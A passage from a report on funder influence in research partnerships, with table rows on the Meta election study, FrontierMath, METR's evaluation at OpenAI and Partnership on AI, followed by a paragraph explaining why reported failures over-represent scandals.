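| Changes in mid-project | Election study | Meta could change the platform during the experiments | A dispute after the study |
| Publication | Election study | Meta's staff pushed to finish the papers with the least worrying expected results first | The outside observer |
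| Publication | FrontierMath | The funder could delay disclosure of its own role | Epoch's account |
| Publication | METR at OpenAI | The subject of the investigation could redact the report | METR's report |
| Termination | Partnership on AI | A dissatisfied member's main remedy was to leave | The resignation letter |

The table cannot show which decisions fail most often, because scandals are more likely to be reported than successes. Some failures also stay hidden. Reporters could request e-mails about MACH15 because a public agency had helped to plan it. If the companies had paid a private laboratory directly, the e-mails would probably have stayed private. The programme run by NSF and Amazon appears to have had far fewer problems than MACH15, and its selection rule is probably part of the reason, but no inquiry has published the partners' e-mails about the call.
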